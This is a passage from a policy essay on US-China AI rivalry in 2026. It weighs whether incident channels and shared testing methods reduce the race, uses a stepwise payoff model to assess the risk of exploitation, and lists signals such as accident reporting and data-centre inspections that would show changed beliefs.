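None of this would have much effect on why the United States wants to stay ahead. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this makes winning so important that no amount of confidence in China's present intentions would justify slowing down. He may have exaggerated to strengthen his hand before the summit. But the agenda was consistent with what he said, since the American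 trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Huxiu.

So the two governments set up a channel for handling accidents but did not address the race itself. That would make sense if both believed they understood each other's aims well enough and mainly feared an accident. The channel helps much less if misread aims are driving the race, because the talks hardly covered those aims.

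### Whether reassurance invites exploitation

Someone who accepts the deterrence model will worry that talks like these help the greedier side, which can use them to buy time, learn how its rival tests models, and make the rival reluctant to impose new restrictions. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought after the May summit that Xi wanted to lock in a favourable truce that would outlast Trump. Beijing could then present later American measures as violations of it. Such complaints would be easy to make because the leaders had agreed to pursue "strategic stability", which the two governments define differently. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written from a conservative American point of view, expected the two sides to test each other's commitments without settling their main conflicts.

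The worry has a precedent in the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret programme. A Chinese sceptic could raise the same objection about the United States, since a country that says it is "leading by a lot" would benefit if both sides froze their positions in the name of safety.

The usual reply is that a government can limit its losses by moving in small steps and checking the response to each. In the earlier example, restraint alone is worth −5 to a government, mutual restraint 4, racing alone 3 and a mutual race 1, and the government races although it sees an 80 percent chance that its rival will hold back. If the contest is divided into ten equal steps, a government that holds back in the first step while its rival races is only 0.6 worse off than in a mutual race, instead of 6. Holding back is still slightly worse for that step alone,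 by 0.04 on average. But if the rival holds back too, the government can continue, and mutual restraint in each of the nine remaining steps is worth 0.3 more to it than a mutual race.

A greedy rival might behave well for nine steps and cheat on the tenth. It would still have restrained itself for nine steps, and its victim would lose 0.6 at the end. This reasoning holds as long as no single step is worth much more than the others and each side can see what the other has done. It fails if one concealed advance in AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, because the last step would then be worth more than all the earlier ones combined. How much a government can safely concede therefore depends on how sudden it expects AI progress to be and how good the inspections are.

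Either side would lose very little if the other exploited the 2026 steps. Either government could abandon the incident channel in a day, and neither has agreed to slow its research or give up any chips. Exchanging testing methods is somewhat riskier, because a rival could learn how to hide a model's abilities from the tests, but officials can choose which methods to share. The objection is therefore weak against what the two sides have agreed so far. But a greedy actor can usually take any step that a security seeker can take without risk, so these steps reveal little about intentions.

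### What changed beliefs would look like

Warmth between leaders is poor evidence of their countries' intentions. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which leaves open what happens when one of them no longer is.

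A government could give better evidence by doing something that it finds awkward and that its other interests don't explain. It might use the channel to report an embarrassing accident before the other side discovered it. After several honest reports, the other side would have more reason to believe it in a crisis. It might also let foreign engineers attach monitoring devices to one of its data centres, perhaps starting with an old one that holds few secrets. If Washington relaxed a restriction because inspectors had shown that a Chinese laboratory did no military work, that would suggest a change of mind. Allowing more Nvidia chip sales would not, because American officials already have commercial reasons to do so.

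The way each side interprets ambiguous news would also show whether its beliefs had changed. If the American government had come to think better of China's intentions, it would not automatically treat a large new Chinese data centre as part of a bid for dominance. Its intelligence agencies might give more weight to commercial explanations, and its officials might ask Beijing about the project before responding to it. Most of this would happen in classified reports and private meetings, but outsiders could watch whether officials still cited Chinese ambitions when they asked for money or new controls.

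The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a dispute over Taiwan could come at any time. In August 2022 China suspended several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. If both governments kept the AI channel open through a similar dispute, each would have some reason to believe that the other valued it for safety. But if one closed it to apply pressure, the other would be right to expect little from it in an emergency.
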